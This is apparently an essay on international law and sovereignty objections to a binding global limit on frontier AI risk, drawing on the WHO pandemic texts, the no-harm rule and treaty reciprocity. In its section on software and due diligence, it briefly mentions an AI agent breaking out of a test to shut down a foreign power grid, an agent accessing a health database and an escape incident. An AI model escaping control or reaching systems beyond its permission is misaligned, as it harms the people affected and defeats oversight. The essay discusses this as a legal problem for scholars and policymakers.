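The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. They require governments to report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO and to maintain the means of detecting them. The WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts, and can then issue recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice.

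When COVID-19 arrived, the International Health Regulations did not mention pandemics. Governments later submitted more than 300 proposals to amend them, according to Health Policy Watch. The first came from the United States and forty other states, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations*. The talks nearly collapsed, but the WHO's members adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of their annual assembly.

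The best-known amendment created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". A communicable disease that already counts as an international emergency reaches this level if it meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
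- it requires rapid, fair and better coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The Director-General decides whether a disease meets these conditions. PAHO (2024), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains that other amendments require each state to have a national authority that coordinates its work under the Regulations. The amendments also set up arrangements for funding.

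States did not have to ratify the amendments, because silence counted as consent. Each government could reject them or enter reservations until 19 July 2025, and they took effect for the others two months later, according to South Centre (2025), a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva. Governments had ten months to decide instead of the previous eighteen, because the WHO's members shortened the period in 2022 on a proposal that the United States co-sponsored. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change and kept the longer period.

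### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty that will bind only the states that ratify it. Its parties must improve their surveillance of diseases, strengthen their health systems and work to prevent infections from passing between animals and people. Most of these duties leave governments wide discretion. For example, a state must have plans for preventing pandemics "subject to the availability of resources". It must also take measures "that it considers appropriate" to protect human, animal and environmental health. This wording resembles the self-judging language of the GATT's security exception.

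Under the firmest commitment, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of their production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. States left the details to an annex.

Article 22(2) of the treaty (The World and Japan Database, 2025) addresses the accountability objection by denying the WHO's secretariat and Director-General "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a party's laws or policies. They cannot, for example, require travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. The body that will review how well states carry out the treaty must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. In the resolution adopting the treaty (WHO, 2025), governments also recognised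 each state's "sovereign prerogative" to consider it under its own constitution.

In committee on 19 May 2025, 124 states voted for the agreement, none voted against, 11 abstained and 59 were absent, including the United States. The full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. These figures come from *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025), a World Socialist Web Site article that criticizes the treaty as far too weak.

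### The objections of governments

President Joe Biden's administration negotiated the amendments, and in June 2024 his health secretary, Xavier Becerra, praised them as a way to hold other countries accountable. Trump took office in January 2025, and his administration rejected the amendments on 18 July, a day before the deadline.

The US health department, HHS (2025), claimed in a press release that the amendments would let the WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit". Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio were more measured in a joint statement that HHS published the same day. They complained of vague terms, too little public input and undue influence on American health policy, which they said should follow "the values and will of the American people, not unelected global actors". Kennedy also warned of "narrative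 management, propaganda, and censorship", according to The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations*.

He had put the accountability objection most plainly in a message to the WHO's assembly that May. WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports him saying that the organisation often acted as if it had forgotten that its members "must remain accountable to their own citizens".

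Italy's health minister, Orazio Schillaci, rejected the amendments by letter on the same day as the United States, 9colonne reports. Italy had also abstained on the Pandemic Agreement, and Schillaci said the abstention was a way to reaffirm states' sovereignty in public health. Slovakia had asked for the committee vote, and its prime minister, Robert Fico, objected that the agreement violated states' sovereignty. In late 2023, New Zealand's incoming coalition resisted the shorter deadline because it wanted time to put the amendments to a "national interest test".

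The other abstainers were Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland and Russia. Their abstentions are weak evidence for the accountability objection, because a government may also abstain if its parliament is still reviewing a text or if it wants more help for poor countries.

### Withdrawals and an unfinished annex

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, "freeing itself from its constraints", according to HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* (2026). Argentina had announced its departure in February 2025, when a government spokesman said Argentines would not let an international body intervene in their sovereignty, least of all in their health. The WHO replied to the United States that it had recommended masks, vaccines and distancing during COVID-19 but had never imposed mandates or lockdowns, according to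 The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026).

By late 2026 no state had ratified the Pandemic Agreement, because states cannot sign it until the assembly adopts the annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and now hope to finish in time for the assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The treaty then needs sixty ratifications. Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, expected that this could take years.

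Developed countries want researchers and companies to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries fear that they would then hand over data on dangerous pathogens with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. The accountability objection helped drive out the WHO's largest funder, but a dispute over how to share data and vaccines fairly has kept the remaining members from signing.

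Negotiators have also struggled to define the pathogens that the annex would cover. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that they were still discussing the term "pathogen with pandemic potential" in September 2026. A treaty on frontier AI would similarly have to define its capability thresholds, though governments have far less experience with dangerous models than with dangerous pathogens.

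The United States has since extended its objection to non-binding texts. The World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) reports that the United States blocked a UN declaration that autumn, and that Erica Schwartz, the head of its disease control agency, cited "divisive ideologies" and the unfinished talks on pathogens. The site is openly hostile to the Trump administration, so its account of American motives should be read with caution.

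### The claims beside the texts

Neither text lets the WHO order a lockdown. The 2024 amendments kept the WHO's recommendations non-binding. During the talks, some governments had proposed deleting the word "non-binding" and requiring states to follow the recommendations in an emergency, but negotiators dropped both ideas. Critics of the early proposals were therefore objecting to real proposals, but these were no longer in the text when the United States rejected the amendments. According to a Reuters story reposted by Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan (2025), both texts leave health policy to national governments.

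The Regulations are more likely to discourage travel restrictions than to demand them. Article 43 lets a state go beyond the WHO's advice, but its measures may not restrict international traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well. If the measures interfere significantly with traffic, the state must give the WHO its reasons, and the WHO may ask it to reconsider. These limits are weak in practice. On 30 January 2020 the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency and advised against travel restrictions. The next day Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, and the WHO had no power to stop him.

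Kennedy and Rubio also said that the amendments compel countries to adopt digital health documents. Under the amended Article 35, states may issue health documents in digital or non-digital form.

Other complaints are better founded, because a declaration can matter even if it binds nobody. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox an international emergency although most of his expert committee had advised against it. One unelected official thus made the decision alone, although he could issue only advice. National law can give such a declaration more weight. Under quarantine rules that American health officials issued in 2017, a WHO declaration is one of the events that can count as a public health emergency, a term that helps determine whom federal officials may detain. American officials wrote that provision and can remove it, but few voters would know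 it exists.

The Pandemic Agreement would make these decisions more consequential, because once it is in force, declaring a pandemic emergency would require the manufacturers to supply the WHO. A country whose factories make the vaccines might then have fewer doses for its own people in the first months because of a finding by an official it cannot remove. The companies would have agreed to this by contract and their governments by treaty, but during a pandemic voters may well not see it as something their country agreed to.

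The complaint about vague duties also has some basis. The amended Regulations require states to be able to communicate about health risks, "including addressing misinformation and disinformation", but define neither term. A government could comply by publishing better information, and nothing in the text requires censorship. But a government that wanted to censor its critics could claim that the Regulations required it to act.

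Parliamentary scrutiny was the weakest point of the process. Governments settled the final amendments on the day they adopted them, so no parliament could study the exact text before the vote. Parliaments then had ten months to study it, but where the law did not require their approval, a government could bind its country by doing nothing. The United States had joined the 2005 version of the Regulations without a Senate vote. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged Biden not to join any new pandemic agreement and said they would consider it a treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

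American voters did get a say, largely because the new president happened to take office while the period for rejection was still open. If the amendments had come a year earlier, the Biden administration's silence would have bound its successor.

The American criticisms also conflict with each other. When it announced the withdrawal, the health department complained that the WHO had been slow to declare an emergency in 2020 and had praised China despite signs that it was suppressing information. But the WHO could not force China to share what it knew, and giving it that power over governments would mean loosening limits that also protect the United States.

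### A limit that really would bind

Article 22(2) did not end the dispute. Slovakia and Italy continued to raise sovereignty objections after negotiators included the clause, and the United States stayed away from the vote. The dispute is an imperfect test of such clauses, because the amendments that the United States rejected are in a different text, which does not deny the WHO's powers as explicitly. The clause may also have helped win over some of the 124 states that voted in favour. Still, the dispute suggests that drafters of a frontier AI treaty cannot count on careful wording to reassure people who distrust the institution.

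Rules that set a global limit on AI risk could not copy the clause denying the WHO any authority to require specific actions, because it would make the limit voluntary. The health texts set no tolerable level of pandemic risk, even for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The Pandemic Agreement only requires national plans that cover how such laboratories manage biological risks, and does not say how likely an escape may be. The AI limit would go much further. If state A's share of the tolerable risk were 1 in 20,000 a year and its AI laboratories exceeded it, A would have to make them safer or stop some of their work.

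Kennedy's department wrongly said that the WHO could order lockdowns, but an AI treaty could halt a laboratory. The accountability objection is therefore stronger against a binding AI limit than against either health text. It is weaker in one respect, because a halt would directly restrict a few companies and their customers, while a lockdown confines a whole population.

National parliaments could answer part of the objection by voting on the limit itself. If A's parliament ratified a limit of 1 in 20,000, its voters would know who had accepted it and could elect people who promised to leave the treaty. An international body would then only apply the limit, but doing so would still take a good deal of judgement. If A's and B's experts disagreed as widely as in the earlier example, whoever chose between their estimates would decide whether A's laboratories could continue. So voters would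 need to know how the treaty selects its experts, and the experts would have to publish their reasoning as far as secrecy allows.

Changes to the limit raise the same concern. If states were bound by any change they did not reject in time, as with the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, changes would take effect faster than through ratification. But a government could then accept a stricter or looser limit without a public debate, unless national law required a parliamentary vote first.

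Emergencies are harder, because a parliament may need time to act. Suppose the treaty permits a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 of an event that kills a million people, and international inspectors find that A's laboratories are running a risk of 1 in 5,000. Giving A's parliament a month to decide whether to halt the work would add about 12 deaths on average. If the inspectors put the yearly risk at 1 in 100, the same delay would add about 830. A treaty could therefore leave smaller breaches to a parliamentary vote and require an immediate halt for very large ones, with A's parliament able to review the halt afterwards.

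Even so, a parliament that could end the halt could also restart the dangerous work, and A's voters would have the final say over it. In either case, nearly all the expected deaths would still be in other countries, where people cannot remove A's government, just as Americans cannot remove the head of the WHO.

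## The reply from harm across borders

Supporters of a global risk limit reply that a state developing frontier AI puts people in other countries at risk. Sovereignty gives all states equal authority, each over its own territory. If an engineered virus or a cyberattack from frontier AI can spread to other countries, a government that tolerates a high risk at home also makes that choice for people over whom it has no authority. Its freedom therefore does not extend to overriding the equal freedom of other states.

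The argument shares Kratsios's premise that each people should decide for itself, and it is much older than AI. In 1928 the Swiss arbitrator Max Huber settled a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over an island near the Philippines. He wrote that a state's exclusive authority over its territory comes with a duty to protect the rights of other states within that territory.

### How much of the harm would fall abroad

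In the running example, state A's half of the permitted risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, which means an average of 50 deaths a year. If these deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, 2 would be in A and 48 in other countries. B's laboratories would also cause an average of 50 deaths a year, 8 or 9 of them in B and the rest abroad. About nine in ten of the expected deaths would be outside the country that allowed the work.

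The harm might not fall evenly. Even if half the deaths from A's laboratories were in A, because its cities relied most on the computer systems that failed, 25 people a year would still die abroad. A pandemic could instead harm other countries more, since those with few hospitals would probably lose a larger share of their people than A would.

This split affects what a government will pay for safety. Suppose new security rules would halve A's risk and cost as much as A normally spends to save 10 lives a year. The rules would save 25 lives a year, but only 1 of them in A. A's government would reject the rules if it counted only its own people, but adopt them if it counted everyone. Officials could reject them without being reckless, just by putting their own voters first, as they should according to the accountability objection.

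But equal sovereignty also protects A. If states could forbid any foreign activity that carried some risk for them, neither A nor those states could run a nuclear power station. The law therefore has to separate the risks from abroad that states must accept from those they need not. Courts and arbitrators have worked on this distinction for nearly ninety years.

### The no-harm rule from 1938 to 2025

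The no-harm rule is a state's duty under customary law not to let its territory be used to cause significant harm to other states. Customary law comes from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind them without a treaty.

The rule's best-known early case concerned a smelter at Trail in Canada, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the American border. The two governments agreed to arbitration. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties. In 1941 it held that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also set a numerical limit on the smelter's sulphur emissions, though only after scientists had studied the fumes for years.

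In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The case is useful for AI because it did not concern pollution and the ruling did not depend on Albania having laid the mines.

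Governments restated the rule at Stockholm in 1972 and in Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration in 1992. Both texts affirm, in a single sentence, each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources under its own policies and its responsibility to ensure that activities under its control do not damage the environment elsewhere.

The fullest text on dangerous activities is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defined risk by both the probability and the size of harm, covering a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, and states have to tolerate effects that are less than significant. A 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a million deaths would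 very probably count as a risk of disastrous harm, though the Commission gave no numbers. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, used a similar definition in a resolution on the environment of areas outside any state's jurisdiction.

The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and by 2015 governments had concluded no treaty based on them (International Law Commission, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*). They are good evidence of customary law, but a state can argue that not every part of them has become binding.

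In 2010 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river. It held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and must first assess any industrial project that may have a significant effect across the border. The Court declared that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but it did not find that the operating mill had polluted the river unlawfully, and the mill stayed open.

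A year later, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on what governments must do when they sponsor companies that mine the deep seabed. It held that a state fails to meet its obligations if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the science is uncertain. The chamber also declined to give developing countries a generally looser standard, because companies could then look for a lenient sponsor. AI laboratories might similarly look for a country exempt from a global risk limit.

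In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described the standard of care for greenhouse gas pollution of the sea as stringent. The International Court of Justice described the standard for the climate the same way in its advisory opinion of July 2025. That opinion also extended the no-harm rule beyond direct harm between neighbours to global harm and to risks that many states create together, and both extensions matter for AI. The Court also explained that a government is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies, so nobody has to show that the companies acted on its behalf.

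Advisory opinions do not bind states, but customary law does. Foster points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that customary climate duties will bind the United States even after it has left the Paris Agreement. A developer state that stayed out of an AI treaty would likewise be bound by any customary duty of care that covers AI.

### What due diligence would require

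The no-harm rule is a duty of due diligence, which means taking all reasonable measures against a harm. The law judges a state's conduct and not the result. A careful state has complied even if a disaster happens anyway, while a careless one has broken the rule even if it is lucky. Applied to frontier AI, the Commission's articles and the Court's opinion suggest that state A would have to:

- assess the possible harm to other countries before it authorises dangerous work, and keep looking for dangers that it has missed;
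- pass laws that bind private laboratories and require them to get permission in advance;
- supervise the laboratories, enforce the rules, and withdraw permission from those that break them where necessary;
- notify and consult other states when planned work puts them at significant risk;
- take more care as the danger, scientific knowledge and its own means increase.

Governments have sometimes accepted this kind of responsibility for private companies. In 1986 a fire at a warehouse of the chemical company Sandoz in Switzerland polluted the Rhine. The International Law Commission reports that the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

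Ordinary domestic standards of care may not be enough when harm crosses borders. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the United States later claimed damages from Britain. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in domestic affairs. The United States argued that it meant care in proportion to the size of the matter and the power of the state. In 1872 the arbitrators leaned towards the American view and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to change inadequate laws. This precedent fits poorly with the current American claim that rules for American AI are a matter for Americans alone.

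Due diligence should still appeal to governments that reject a global risk limit. They would not have to negotiate a new treaty or submit to a new regulator, and each could choose how to meet the duty. One state could license private laboratories, for example, while another ran its own. The duty also adapts as the technology changes, because reasonable care includes using better tests as researchers develop them. Courts may consult non-binding standards when they decide what care a state should have taken.

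### Software under a rule written for fumes

It is uncertain whether the rule covers harm from software. All of the International Court of Justice's judgments on harm prevention have come in disputes over cross-border environmental effects, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. The Commission also limited its 2001 articles to harm that arises through the "physical consequences" of an activity, in order to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy. The activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. The fumes at Trail easily pass this test, but an AI model is a file of numbers and does harm only when a person or a machine acts on its output.

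The International Law Commission gave the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the danger that the stockpile explodes by accident, but not the deliberate firing of the weapons, because storing them does not by itself mean that anyone will fire them. An AI agent that broke out of a test and shut down a foreign power grid would resemble the accidental explosion, while a terrorist who used a model to make a virus would resemble a government that decided to fire the weapons. So the articles may cover a loss of control but not deliberate misuse, which is one of the main dangers. A June 2001 draft also excluded harm that flowed "from an intervening policy decision". The Commission dropped those words from the final text, which leaves a little more room to cover harm that depends on someone's later choice.

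The Corfu Channel case is a better precedent for misuse, because Albania was responsible for failing to warn of a danger that someone else may have created. But Albania knew about the mines, whereas a government seldom knows that a particular user is planning an attack. The precedent would be most useful if a government knew that criminals were using a model and did nothing. The law on cross-border harm fits worst when the harm has no physical effects. For example, the 2001 articles would probably not apply if the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health database only copied records.

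States disagree about whether they have a similar legal duty in cyberspace. In UN talks they have accepted a voluntary norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. France, Germany and Japan consider due diligence in cyberspace a legal duty, while Britain and Israel have said that state practice does not yet support a binding rule. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* considers what the climate opinion could mean for this debate. The opinion's stringent standard may not carry over easily to AI, because the Court relied on firmly established science about a danger to every state, and the evidence about catastrophic AI risk is much less settled.

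Human rights law might avoid the problem of physical consequences. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life, which requires governments to act against threats to life, and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. If they are right, the duty would apply whether the threat came from fumes or software. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. China has not ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States has long denied that it applies to people outside American territory.

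Druzin and colleagues also rely on general agreement that the risk is not zero. Hardly any technology has zero risk, so this agreement supports some government action but doesn't establish how much. Other work on AI and cross-border harm concerns a different problem. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, for example, applies due diligence to the environmental effects of data centres rather than to what models can do.

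### Showing that a state should have known and caused the harm

A state is not responsible for harm that no well-informed observer could have foreseen. But it cannot excuse itself by saying that its officials underestimated the danger, because the Commission's test is what an informed observer would have known. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war this century. The survey is good evidence that informed people saw the danger, though it is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the US government could hardly call a similar escape unforeseeable.

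Affected states could complain before any disaster. The International Court of Justice explained in 2025 that a state can break its duty without causing any damage. If state A let laboratories do dangerous work without a risk assessment, Norway could object at once. It would need to prove causation only if it wanted compensation, in which case the Court would require "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage.

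Foster (2025) finds that the Court sketched a way to prove such a link for climate damage. Scientists first establish whether climate change caused an event, and a court then decides how far a particular state's conduct contributed. Proving the link might be easier for AI in one respect, because investigators could perhaps trace an event to a single model, while climate damage comes from emissions all over the world. It would be harder if an attacker had used several models or destroyed the records. An affected state could also struggle to get evidence, because most of it would be in A. In the Corfu case the Court let Britain rely on inferences because Albania controlled the territory, and an affected state could ask for the same treatment.

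It would also have to show that proper care would have prevented the event. Suppose A's laboratories run a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 because the government does not enforce its rules, and enforcement would have cut the risk to 1 in 20,000. If the event happens, there is about a 75% chance that enforcement would have prevented it. If enforcement would only have halved the risk, that chance is 50%. Experts would dispute all of these figures.

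The Court has required strong proof of causation. In 2007 it found that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it ordered no compensation because it could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have stopped the killing. A could similarly argue that the terrorists would otherwise have used B's model.

That argument might save A from paying, but it would not excuse A's carelessness. In the same judgment, the Court held that a state cannot escape its duty by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. If this reasoning applies to AI, a developer state cannot defend its lax rules by pointing out that a rival's rules are also lax.

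### Who could sue, and what they could recover

The International Court of Justice can decide a case between states only if both have consented. Neither the United States nor China now accepts its jurisdiction in general. The Trail tribunal likewise could rule only because Canada and the United States had agreed to arbitration. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate, without American or Chinese consent, but the opinion would bind neither country.

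If a court did have jurisdiction, many states might be able to sue. The Court held in 2025 that states owe their duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole, because states have a common interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state can therefore demand that a wrongdoer stop, though only an injured state can claim compensation for itself. An AI-assisted pandemic would also concern every state, but no international court has extended this reasoning to such a case.

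Compensation works worst for the largest disasters. If a disaster that began in A's laboratories killed a million people, 960,000 of them would be abroad. At an illustrative $1 million each, A would owe $960 billion, which a large, rich country could pay over several years. If it killed a billion people, A would owe $960 trillion, about eight times the world's annual output, and might no longer have a working government. The threat of having to pay therefore gives A little extra reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

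States have rarely recovered much compensation for cross-border disasters. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union. The International Law Commission preferred prevention to compensation partly because money often cannot restore what victims had before an accident.

Governments could still arrange compensation for smaller disasters in advance. The International Law Commission later drafted principles on compensating victims of cross-border harm, but it gave them the same scope as its 2001 articles, so the same doubts about software would apply. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that scholars of responsible AI have concentrated on preventing harm and neglected liability and compensation, and outlines a global system for both. Tran acknowledges that such a system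 would need cooperation from states competing in an AI arms race. A fund that laboratories paid into beforehand could help victims without years of litigation, but protection against the largest disasters would still depend mainly on a limit on risk.

### Due diligence without an agreed level of risk

Suppose A passes strict laws, inspects its laboratories, consults other governments and brings its yearly risk down to 1 in 5,000. It could reduce the risk further only by stopping frontier work. A believes it has taken every reasonable measure. Other states reply that its laboratories still cause an average of 192 deaths a year abroad, so the reasonable course is to stop. Both sides accept the due diligence standard but disagree about how much risk is too much.

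The 2001 articles favour A in this dispute. The Commission gave affected states a right to consultation but no veto. If the talks fail, A may go ahead as long as it takes those states' interests into account, though they keep any other legal rights they have. Due diligence would therefore improve how A decides, but A would still choose the level of risk first, subject to any later court ruling.

Judges could instead decide that 1 in 5,000 is too high. The International Court of Justice held that whether a significant risk exists is an objective question, but the Commission conceded that calling harm "significant" also involves a value judgement. A court that ruled on the number would in effect set the tolerable level itself. People who object to unelected officials would probably like this even less than a limit their parliament had ratified.

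Courts have an easier task with the climate than with frontier AI because states have agreed on a temperature goal but have no comparable goal for AI. The Court used the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C to judge whether national climate plans, taken together, are adequate. According to Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), one of the opinion's most profound findings is that several branches of international law require states to work towards that goal. The Court also took full compliance with the climate treaties as a sign that a state substantially meets its customary duties.

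Without an agreed total, as with separate national limits, the risks from several careful states could add up to too much, and no state would clearly be at fault. The Court recognised a similar problem with emissions and held that states must cooperate in good faith on concrete targets or a method for dividing the effort, though it did not require a treaty.

Due diligence can work without an agreed number when a failure is obvious. A government that never assesses the danger to other countries, leaves its laboratories unregulated or hides an escaped agent that threatens other countries would fall short on almost any view of tolerable risk. If such failures are common, correcting them might remove more danger than a precise limit that nobody enforces. But a duty of care cannot by itself determine whether A must stop at 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000. Affected states that want A to meet the stricter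 figure would have to persuade a court to choose it or A to agree to it.

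## The reply that joining a regime is a use of sovereignty

No court is likely to hold A to a stricter limit without its consent, so supporters of a global risk limit have to persuade A's government to agree to one. They argue that signing treaties is part of what a sovereign state does, and that a treaty would also bind B, which A cannot do alone.

### What the *Wimbledon* judgment settled

On 21 March 1921 the steamship *Wimbledon* reached Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions for the Polish naval base at Danzig. German officials turned it away because Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of every nation at peace with it. Britain, France, Italy and Japan took Germany to court.

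In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), Germany argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that it could not give up its rights as a neutral in advance, because they were an essential part of its sovereignty. The judges rejected this argument. They accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but refused to call that an abandonment of sovereignty. They wrote that the right to enter into international engagements "is an attribute of State sovereignty".

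Legally, the 1923 judgment contradicts Kratsios's claim that states sacrifice national self-determination in any international effort that is more than symbolic. A state that could not bind itself would also be weaker, because nobody would have reason to rely on its promises.

The case is an awkward example of free choice, though, since Germany had signed the treaty after losing a war. The judges also said that they would interpret a limit on sovereignty narrowly if its meaning was in doubt. They found the treaty's terms on the canal clear, but a developer state could use this rule if a treaty on frontier AI defined its capability thresholds vaguely.

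Part of the disagreement is about what "sovereignty" means. Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty?*, reviews a book that identifies two views of sovereignty in diplomatic practice. In the first, a state has sovereignty completely or not at all, so a treaty leaves it intact. In the second, sovereignty is a basket of rights, and a treaty can remove some of them. Hans Blix, who later headed the IAEA, used both views in the same book, calling treaty obligations an expression of sovereignty but also writing that they "nibble at the sovereignty" of a state. A government can therefore accept the 1923 judgment and still ask whether the benefits of a treaty are worth the rights it gives up.

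### Membership in good standing

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes went further in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that sovereignty now consists in "membership in reasonably good standing" in international regimes, the rules and institutions through which states manage matters such as trade or nuclear safety, rather than in freedom to act alone. On this view, a state that stays out of a major regime loses some sovereignty, because it loses influence over decisions that still affect it.

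They also thought that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and that more often a government lacks the means to comply, finds the rules unclear or has other priorities. They therefore preferred regular reviews and persuasion to sanctions. An American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol told them that going back on a promise of aid for poorer countries was the hardest thing he had ever had to do. This is good evidence that diplomats care about their standing, but it also shows that this concern doesn't always make them keep their promises.

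The argument is more convincing for most states than for the two that matter most in frontier AI. Kenya could lose a lot if other governments stopped trusting it. The United States has left the WHO and blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years, yet other countries still trade with it and want its technology.

Perez objects instead to the Chayeses' wish for international organisations to shield experts in national ministries from political pressure at home. He calls such experts "Platonic Guardians" with little connection to the public. He also thinks the Chayeses' approach is badly suited to fundamental conflicts of values. Disagreement over how much catastrophic risk to tolerate is such a conflict, so his criticism applies strongly to a global risk limit.

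Jeremy Rabkin, an American legal scholar who defended national sovereignty in *Law without Nations?* (2005), distinguishes consent from delegation. A state consents when it accepts a particular duty, as Germany did for the canal, and delegates when it lets an international body create duties later. Supporters can answer that delegation also begins with consent, but voters who approved a limit of 1 in 20,000 have not approved whatever figure a council may choose ten years later. Rabkin's distinction is therefore an objection to letting an international body set the limit, and a much weaker objection to writing the limit into the treaty.

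### What each side would get

Suppose A and B each run a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 of an event that kills a million people. If A alone cut its risk to 1 in 20,000, about 6 fewer people a year would die in A on average. If B made the same cut in return, 12 fewer would die there each year, for the same sacrifice by A. B has more people, so the two cuts together would save about 51 lives a year in B, compared with 26 if only one country made the cut.

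In *Reciprocity in international relations*, Keohane (1986) calls such an exchange specific reciprocity, in which named partners trade things of equal value. In diffuse reciprocity, states treat their partners as a group and do not keep exact accounts. Each contributes out of a sense of obligation, as long as the group as a whole keeps working.

Rivals have made specific reciprocity work even with valuable weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States destroyed 846 medium-range missiles and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. But risks are harder to count than missiles, and two governments whose experts disagree about the risks will not agree on what an equal exchange would be.

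Diffuse reciprocity does not require states to track what each gives and receives, so it suits easy, frequent help such as warnings about security flaws. It suits a burdensome limit less well, because a state can benefit from others' restraint while contributing little itself.

American officials have started to talk about reciprocity with China. In November 2026 Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither would have to slow down to do this, so it is weak evidence about whether each would accept limits in return for limits on the other.

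### When mutual restraint lasts

The table gives illustrative payoffs for two states, A and B, that decide every three months whether to keep to a limit or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

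*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same idea to AI with a formula. A state's security is U = m − ψn, where m is its own AI capability, n is its rival's and ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. A state that gives up 10 units of capability for safety loses 10 units of security if its rival gives up none, so both states reduce safety to the minimum. But if both give up 10 units, the formula implies that each loses only 2 units of security when ψ is 0.8, and gains 2 when ψ is 1.2.

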